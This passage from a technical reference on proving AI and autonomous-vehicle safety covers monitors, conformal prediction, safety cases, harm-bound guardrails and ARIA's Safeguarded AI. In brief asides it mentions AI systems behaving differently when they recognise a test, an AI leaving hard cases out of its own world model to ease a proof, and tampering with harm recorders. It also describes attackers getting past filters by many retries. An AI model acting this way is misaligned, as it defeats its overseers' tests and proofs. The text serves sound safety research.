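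Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on 2,002 runs of Mountain Car and 194 simulated runs of an underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline. The car had to reach the top of a hill within 110 steps, and the hill was sometimes steeper than the proof assumed. The underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe, with a one-in-three chance that a stuck fin would limit its turns. When the assumptions failed, the car still succeeded 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle 6% of the time.

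In the table, discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen safe case received a higher score than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing would give 0.5. Overstatement is the largest value, across ten confidence ranges, of the predicted safety rate minus the actual rate. A negative value means the method was too cautious in every range.

| Method | Car: discrimination | Car: overstatement | Vehicle: discrimination | Vehicle: overstatement |
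| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Product, squared | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.82 | −0.04 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | −0.02 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.22 |

All the combinations separated safe from unsafe cases better than either monitor alone. The last two methods need data recorded from both monitors together. The product needs only separately calibrated monitors, so it suits parts from different suppliers.

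The team also recalibrated the monitors with a heavier penalty for overconfidence. This made the product cautious for the underwater vehicle (−0.08) but left it overconfident by 0.18 for the car, where predictions above 90% became less cautious. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors for early warning, not for the final decision on safety. That seems right, since an estimate that can be 18 points too high is of little use for checking a threshold of 1 in 1,000.

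### Conformal prediction when conditions change

Conformal prediction can also help predict safety violations during a drive. In *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025) use a learned model to generate possible future paths, calculate the margin by which each would satisfy or violate a safety rule, and then calibrate an interval for that margin.

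At a junction, turning may be safe while going straight on is not, and a single interval for all three options would be too wide to be useful. Its coverage could also be adequate on average but poor for a rare option. Cairoli and colleagues therefore calibrate each option separately.

All this still requires the calibration runs to be exchangeable with the new one, but two kinds of method relax that requirement. Robust conformal prediction assumes a limit on how far conditions can shift. If no kind of situation becomes more than k times as common, a miss rate of α rises to at most kα, as with the old bound on the brakes. Engineers can therefore calibrate at α/k to keep the miss rate at or below α. In the earlier example, low sun rose from 4% to 12% of images, so k is 3. The camera's interval missed the true distance in 4.9% of images before the shift, so the bound after the shift is 14.8%,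 and the actual rate is 10.8%.

However, the engineers have to know k in advance. No finite k covers a kind of vehicle that never appeared in the calibration data, and no amount of past data can show that the limit will hold in the future.

Adaptive conformal prediction assumes no limit on the shift. It adjusts the permitted miss rate after every reading:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. A miss makes the next interval wider, and a hit makes it slightly narrower. If αₜ falls to zero or below, the interval becomes infinite and cannot miss, so αₜ never drifts far outside the range from 0 to 1. Adding up the adjustments then shows that after T readings, starting from α₁ = α = 0.05, the average miss rate differs from α by at most

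(0.95 + η) / (ηT).

With η = 0.01, the average is within 1 percentage point of 5% after 10,000 readings, whatever the weather does.

But the average doesn't show when the misses happen. Starting from αₜ = 0.05, the method can miss six times in a row before the interval becomes infinite. The braking encounter has only five decisions, and two misses at the start are enough to break the rule. The method also has to learn the true distance soon after each reading, which requires another sensor. Once the interval is infinite, the controller has to act as if a vehicle could be directly ahead.

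Neither method shows that the next run is safe. The robust version gives a probability that depends on an untested limit, and the adaptive version describes results over many runs, on which the next run has little effect.

### The fallback controller

An alarm is useful only if the car can then do something safe. Usually, a simple fallback controller takes over from the normal one and, for example, stops the car. The fallback is simple enough to make a proof feasible, but the proof has to cover more than the fallback's own program.

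The fallback must work from every state in which it might take over. As calculated earlier, the braking car needs a gap of more than 35 metres at 20 metres per second. If switching to the fallback takes half a second, the car covers another 10 metres, so the alarm must come while the gap is still more than 45 metres.

Since an alarm can come at any moment, the normal controller must never drive the car into a state from which the fallback cannot recover. A speed limit can enforce this. If a separate sensor reliably detects obstacles up to 45 metres away, the car must stay below 20 metres per second.

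The fallback also can't depend on the assumption that has just failed. If low sun blinds the camera, a fallback that uses the same camera to estimate distance will fail too. Stopping without a distance estimate avoids this, but a sudden stop on a motorway endangers the people behind, so the safety proof has to cover the risk to them.

The probabilities then add up by the union bound:

P(collision) ≤ β + P(an assumption fails without a timely alarm) + P(the fallback takes over and fails),

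where β is the bound for encounters in which the assumptions hold. Suppose an assumption fails in 1 encounter in 100 and the monitor catches 90% of these failures in time. The second term is then 10⁻³, which already uses up the car's whole threshold. If the fallback takes over in 3% of encounters, false alarms included, and fails once in 1,000 of those, the third term is only 3 × 10⁻⁵. In this example, engineers would gain much more from a better monitor than from a better fallback.

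To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most 5% of failures, engineers need to observe 59 failures and get a timely alarm in every one. They can stage known causes of failure, such as low sun or a dirty lens, but not causes that nobody has thought of.

### Safety cases in industry

Companies usually present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use, rather than as a single probability. Aurora's *Welcome to Safety Case 101* notes that the aviation, rail and medical device industries have long used safety cases. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products published in April 2020, requires a strong safety case but doesn't prescribe engineering methods, according to Ansys' *UL4600 Making the Case*.

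*Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* describes how Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries, breaks broad safety claims into specific ones by "logical decomposition". Employees support the specific claims with evidence about the product, such as test results, and about the process that produced those results. The company then assesses the evidence claim by claim and reports the status to a safety board every quarter. This resembles the contracts described earlier, because a claim holds if the claims below it hold. But a logical decomposition has no probabilities to add up. If each of 100 supporting claims had a 1% chance of being false, the union bound on the chance that at least one was false would be 100%, which guarantees nothing about the top claim.

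In June 2026, the consultancy Edge Case announced the results of a three-month audit of Aurora's safety case. Edge Case reviewed the structure of the whole argument but only a sample of the claims, and compared them with UL 4600, ISO 26262 and other guidance. It found the case well structured, in line with best practice and actively maintained. The announcement does not include a failure rate.

Aurora commissioned the audit, and its chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case says Urmson has no part in selecting projects or influencing reports. Edge Case also judged Aurora partly against UL 4600, a standard whose creation it helped lead. These ties don't make the findings wrong, but they make the audit less independent than one by a regulator or an unconnected firm.

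Other audits have also looked mainly at process. Waymo (2025) reports that the testing company TÜV SÜD reviewed documents and interviewed staff to examine how Waymo manages its safety case. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) states that systematic ways of evaluating safety cases are still underdeveloped.

The work of NVIDIA, which supplies computers and software for self-driving cars, is closer to the methods in this reference. At a conference in Berlin, the company presented Halos SAFE, a set of tools and procedures for gathering safety evidence from simulation, road tests and vehicles in service. Motor1's *Comment prouver qu'une voiture autonome est sûre* notes that Halos SAFE is neither a certification nor a guarantee of safety.

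*NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, a technical brief by Topan, Anand and colleagues, describes what appears to be the same framework under an earlier name. It gives each safety requirement its own target and level of certainty. For example, a fully self-driving car might be allowed at most one camera error relevant to a lane change in 10,000 hours. The brief applies the 3/p rule, so showing that a car meets a target of one failure in 20,000 hours takes about 60,000 hours of driving without a failure. It also requires engineers to measure the errors of their simulators and automatic labelling tools and account for them in the safety argument.

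But the brief has no rule for combining these targets into a figure for the whole car. The overall goal is at most one fatality in 10⁷ to 10⁸ hours. If the camera makes one error in 10,000 hours, even the looser goal allows at most 1 in 1,000 of those errors to be fatal, and only if nothing else causes a death. Showing that so few errors are fatal would require the kind of closed-loop analysis described earlier. Topan and colleagues use closed-loop simulation, but to test individual requirements.

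The combination will also get harder as components merge. NVIDIA promotes "end-to-end" driving, in which one large network turns sensor data directly into a path. Such a car has no separate distance estimate to put in a contract. NVIDIA pairs its driving model with independent safety checks, which may be easier to verify than the network.

### Software updates

NVIDIA expects cars to receive new features by wireless update throughout their lives. Its framework handles these updates mainly by retesting. The simulator, the driving software and the program that scores the results have standard interfaces, so engineers can insert a new version of the software and repeat the same tests. After release, engineers use data from customers' cars to check whether failure rates and driving conditions match their assumptions. Topan and colleagues call the safety case a "living document" for this reason.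 Torc, another developer of self-driving lorries, wants the automated systems that build and test its software to also produce the evidence for its safety case.

Checking customers' driving conditions is an informal version of the third step of Peper and colleagues' method, and a large fleet could supply the data that their experiments lacked. But this check may miss the effects of a new perception network, whose errors may differ from the old one's even on the same road. Engineers can run the new network on the old recordings, but the brief contains no rule for deciding which earlier evidence still counts.

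Reusing the same tests also weakens them. If engineers fix the failures they find in 60,000 recorded hours and then test the new version on the same recordings, those hours are no longer a random sample of what the car will meet. The new version could pass without a failure and still miss its target on the road. Topan and colleagues list this overfitting among the problems to guard against. The simplest protection is to keep some recordings that nobody uses during development, but each set gives an unbiased test only once, so a company that updates its software every month would need a new set each time.

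## Applying these methods to general-purpose AI

Emergency braking has one dangerous event and a few quantities to track. A general-purpose AI system, such as a language model that writes software, gives medical advice and operates other programs, can cause harm in more ways than anyone has listed. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that above some level of risk its developers should still have to provide quantitative evidence of safety, as makers of aircraft do. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts, each of which corresponds to steps of the design process described so far:

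| Part | What it is | For the braking car | Design step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World model | A mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world | Equations of motion, limits on other traffic, error bounds for camera and brakes | Bounding components and writing contracts |
| Safety specification | A mathematical description of which effects are acceptable | A gap above 5 metres in all but 1 in 1,000 encounters | Setting the threshold |
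| Verifier | A procedure that returns a proof or a probability bound | A model checker or reachability tool | Combining bounds and verifying the loop |

Dalrymple and colleagues also want engineers to be able to monitor the world model while the system runs, which corresponds to keeping the bound valid after deployment. Choosing components has no counterpart in their proposal, because it doesn't depend on how developers built the AI.

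The verifier doesn't need to inspect the AI's internals either. Suppose a language model writes a new controller for the braking car. Nobody could write a useful contract for the language model itself, but a verifier can check the controller and reject it if the check fails. This approach works well when the output is a program with a known function. But if the output is advice to a patient, the world model has to predict what the patient will do with it.

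Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 (none) to level 5 (a specification that holds in every possible world, so no model is needed). A learned simulator that nobody can inspect is level 1, a causal model that human experts have fully audited is level 3, and a model formally verified against the laws of physics is level 4. They place hand-built models, including those for self-driving cars, at level 4 or 5. That seems too high. The braking car's model includes assumptions about traffic that the laws of physics don't imply, so level 3 is closer.

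### A harm bound when the true model is unknown

A verifier that relies on a single world model can approve a dangerous action if that model is wrong. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses many candidate models, called theories. Each theory assigns a probability to every possible observation and a probability of harm to any proposed action. Engineers give each theory a prior probability, update that probability with data, and block an action if any sufficiently plausible theory assigns it too high a probability of harm.

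To decide which theories are plausible enough, rank them by posterior probability. A theory belongs to the set S if it has at least a share α of the combined posterior probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. Let i* be the true theory, P(i*) its prior probability, D the data so far and x the proposed action with its context. If α < δ · P(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | x, i*, D) ≤ max over i in S of P(harm | x, i, D).

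The true probability of harm is no higher than the highest probability of harm under any theory in S. The bound holds simultaneously for all actions and times, so engineers don't need to divide δ among repeated checks.

The proof uses the fact that, when the data come from the true theory, the reciprocal of that theory's posterior probability never rises on average. The reciprocal starts at 1/P(i*), so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, the posterior stays above δ · P(i*), which is enough to keep the true theory in S. This probability is over the data that the true theory might have produced, so the result has the same form as the soundness definition given at the start, even though the method is Bayesian.

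The theorem assumes a countable set of theories that includes the true one, a nonzero prior on the true theory, exact posteriors, and a yes-or-no definition of harm. It doesn't assume that the observations are independent or identically distributed.

For example, suppose an AI agent proposes to delete a folder, and there are three theories about what it holds:

| Contents of the folder | Posterior probability | Probability of harm if deleted |
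| --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary files | 90% | 0.01% |
| Old backups | 9% | 0.05% |
| Records that a running program needs | 1% | 20% |

Averaging over the theories gives a 0.21% probability of harm. If the true theory had a prior of at least 10% and the engineers want 95% confidence, α must be below 0.005. At α = 0.004, the third theory is in S, so the bound is 20%. At α = 0.05, S would exclude the third theory and the bound would be 0.05%, which is 400 times too low if that theory is true.

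Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that doesn't require finding S. The bound is the largest product of posterior and harm probability, here 0.2%, divided by δ · P(i*), which gives 40%. If the true theory's prior were only 1%, the bound would be 400%, which is useless.

If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability is eventually enough on its own. But the theorem doesn't give the number of observations this takes.

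### When the true theory has little prior weight

Nobody knows how much prior weight, P(i*), the true theory has. For a fixed α, the guaranteed confidence is about 1 − α/P(i*). With α = 0.004, the confidence is 96% if the prior was 10% and 60% if it was 1%. If the prior was 0.4% or lower, the theorem gives no guarantee.

Engineers can lower α, but this makes S larger. If the true theory's prior is one in a million, 95% confidence requires α below 5 × 10⁻⁸. At that α, S can contain up to 14 million theories even when the leading theory has half the posterior probability, and any one of them can block the action.

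If the true theory has a prior of zero, no amount of data can raise its probability, because updating multiplies the prior by how well the theory fits. For independent data, the posterior then settles on the theories whose overall predictions come closest to the truth. Such a theory might predict ordinary traffic very well but leave out overturned lorries. Bengio and colleagues include bounds that need only partial theories in their list of open problems. This problem seems the most important of them, because a complete theory of everything an AI agent might affect is hard to imagine.

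The data may also contain wrong records of harm. Suppose one theory is that a variable is 1 when harm occurs, and another is that it is 1 when the system records harm. Both theories fit the data equally well until the recorder first fails, after which the second fits better. If α is small enough, both are in S until that failure, so the guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper with the recorder, provided that tampering is a harm under the true theory.

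### Carrying uncertainty through many steps

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, each depending on the results of earlier ones. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for this. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality over n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If a model errs with probability ε at each step, the probability that it gets all n steps right is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about 37% for ε = 0.1% and 1,000 steps. To keep the probability of any error below 10⁻³ over 1,000 steps, ε must be about one in a million. The formula assumes that ε is the error probability at each step given that all earlier steps were right. If ε is instead the error rate at each step averaged over all runs, the union bound guarantees only a success probability of at least 1 − nε, which is zero for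 ε = 0.1% and 1,000 steps.

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a small simulated agent that isn't a language model. The agent chooses one of ten actions at each step, for up to 25 steps. Each action has an unknown average reward, and a reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the episode. A guardrail blocks any action whose estimated probability of causing an explosion exceeds a limit. The team ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

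- A guardrail that knew the true theory almost eliminated explosions when the limit was low. With a limit of 10% they were frequent, as expected, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each cause an explosion in 93% of runs.
- A guardrail that averaged over theories, which has no guarantee about the true one, also prevented explosions at low limits and allowed many at high ones.
- A guardrail based on S rejected almost every action when α was close to zero and very few when it was close to 1. For values in between it performed much like the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

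This experiment has 1,024 equally likely theories, so 95% confidence requires α below about 0.00005. The proof of the guarantee is correct, but in this test the agent can do almost nothing when α is that small. With a large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

For a language model, developers can use a measure that is easier to obtain, such as the probability the model assigns to its own words or how often repeated attempts agree. If each of 20 steps scores 99%, multiplying the scores gives 82%. This number is a heuristic because the scores may not match how often the model is right, and errors at different steps are related. An agent that misreads its instructions at step 2 can carry out the remaining 18 steps with high scores and still do the wrong job. The product may still help developers decide which runs a person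 should check.

Developers can bound the failure rate by testing the score as part of the system. Suppose they decide in advance to let the agent finish unaided only when the product is above 0.8, then test the agent on new, randomly chosen tasks. If 299 accepted runs in a row succeed, they can claim with 95% confidence that at most 1% of accepted runs fail. Bounding each of the 20 steps separately would take far more tests, as it did for the ten car components. The claim covers only tasks like those in the test, done by the same model with the same tools.

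### Models, harms and adversaries

Critics object that the world is too complex to model adequately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee is weaker where knowledge is poor. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated harmful plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. Finally, they argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that writing down a model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

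The last reply is right, but stating an assumption doesn't establish how likely it is to hold. The argument from dangerous AI shows at most that some accurate model could exist, perhaps inside a network that nobody can inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and understandable. They suggest letting people in the model do anything within a permitted set, without assigning probabilities to their actions. This is sound if the set is large enough, but it has the same drawback as letting the vehicle ahead stop instantly. If users in the model may follow any advice in the most harmful way, hardly any advice passes the safety check.

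Harm is also hard to define. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, engineers would need a definition of harm and a detailed model of each answer's consequences. They could instead require that it never gives advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. Dalrymple and colleagues propose using simpler substitutes for harm in particular settings, or several specifications at once. Bengio and colleagues would treat different readings of a written rule as different theories, so that a plausible strict reading could block an action. This handles ambiguity only among the readings that a person or program has included.

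Even a perfect definition of harm would have to be paired with a permitted rate of harm. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, puts defining harms and acceptable risks first among ten gaps in regulation. The maker of the braking car had to choose its own threshold, and a chatbot developer would have to do the same.

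Adversaries cause a different problem, because a test on randomly chosen inputs bounds the average error and an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Suppose a filter misses 1 in 10,000 harmful requests. An attacker who tries 10,000 independent variations has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and a skilled attacker needs fewer. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users got round ChatGPT's restrictions within a day of its release, after months of evaluation. The AI can also be the adversary, if it recognises a test and behaves differently in it. Test runs and real runs are then not exchangeable, however carefully the engineers sampled the tests.

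This is the proponents' main argument for proof, since a proof can cover every input. There is good evidence for it in software. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* cites a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a manned helicopter. But those components were programs with exact specifications. The harm bound of Bengio and colleagues allows conditions to change over time, but the true theory then has to describe the attackers. In practice, a neural network would also have to estimate the probabilities, and they say it is still an unsolved problem to stop an agent from finding actions that fool the network.

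### The Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest attempt covered here to build such a system. Dalrymple led it at first, and Ammann, another contributor to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, now directs it. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Its backers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

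Throughout the design process, each kind of model has its own language. Differential equations describe the car's motion, Markov models its random errors, and string diagrams the way components connect. In the theory part of the programme, Ammann wants a common language, based on category theory, in which people and AI agents can combine all of these. It should allow continuous as well as finite states, and handle both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can justify a single probability, as with the imprecise probabilities described earlier. Ammann compares this goal to the relational model of 1970, the basis of modern databases.

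ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the intended result as a single, dissertation-length definition of these languages. The researchers include Sam Staton, Alexandra Silva and Radu Calinescu, whose work on named unknowns, program logic and Markov models appeared in earlier sections. ARIA marks Silva's project and several others as closed, while Staton's and Calinescu's are still active. Two other grant holders, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper in April 2026 on combining Lyapunov functions through assumptions and guarantees. In May, however, Ammann still described the common language and the software toolkit as goals of the programme, which ends in late 2027.

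The programme's aims have changed more than its theory. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped the second phase of the machine-learning part shortly before applications closed because it expected ordinary AI progress to provide many of the capabilities that the phase's £18 million was meant to develop. It moved the money to the toolkit. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight new projects with £22 million in funding will test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use.

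The change of direction makes sense because software has the exact specifications that proofs need. But ARIA once gave the programme's aim as developing safety standards for "transformational AI", whereas the new projects use AI to verify other systems. Their success would provide little evidence about whether a general-purpose AI is safe. Dalrymple has also become more pessimistic. In an interview reported in Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* in January 2026, he said that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable was unlikely to arrive in time, and that limiting the damage was the next best thing.

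### What AI-written proofs change

ARIA expected AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and this has happened faster than the rest of its plan. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of hundreds of new mathematical results on 6 October. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof comes with a version in the proof-checking language Lean.

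thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports an average of about three hours of computing per solution. For ten earlier results, OpenAI put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000 in total, in a statement quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

When Aaronson wrote, almost nobody understood any of the October proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. This matters less for a safety argument, because if Lean accepts a proof that a controller always brakes in time, engineers can rely on it without following the steps, as they already do with the AI-written proofs in ScenicProver. They still have to understand exactly what the theorem states.

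A formal proof can differ from the written proof it is meant to check. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) finds such differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. For example, one lemma in the written proof claims a stronger estimate than its Lean counterpart, so the Lean check doesn't establish that the written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the comparison, still thinks the Lean code solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

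Mathematicians could sort this out because the Navier-Stokes problem has a short, agreed statement to compare with the code. A safety theorem has no such statement, and its assumptions include a whole world model that someone has to write specifically for it. If the assumptions contradict one another, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. An AI that writes both the model and the proof could also make its task easier by leaving difficult cases, such as overturned lorries, out of the model. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, and part of the programme develops ways for people to audit them.

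Making proofs easier to produce still helps a great deal. Engineers can prove a controller correct again after every software update, and use AI to search for barrier certificates that would be hard to find by hand but are easier to check. They could also use more detailed models. Even if AI wrote every proof for the braking car, the camera and the brakes would still need thousands of failure-free tests. A language model that advises patients would need tests too, and its engineers would first have to decide what counts as a failure.
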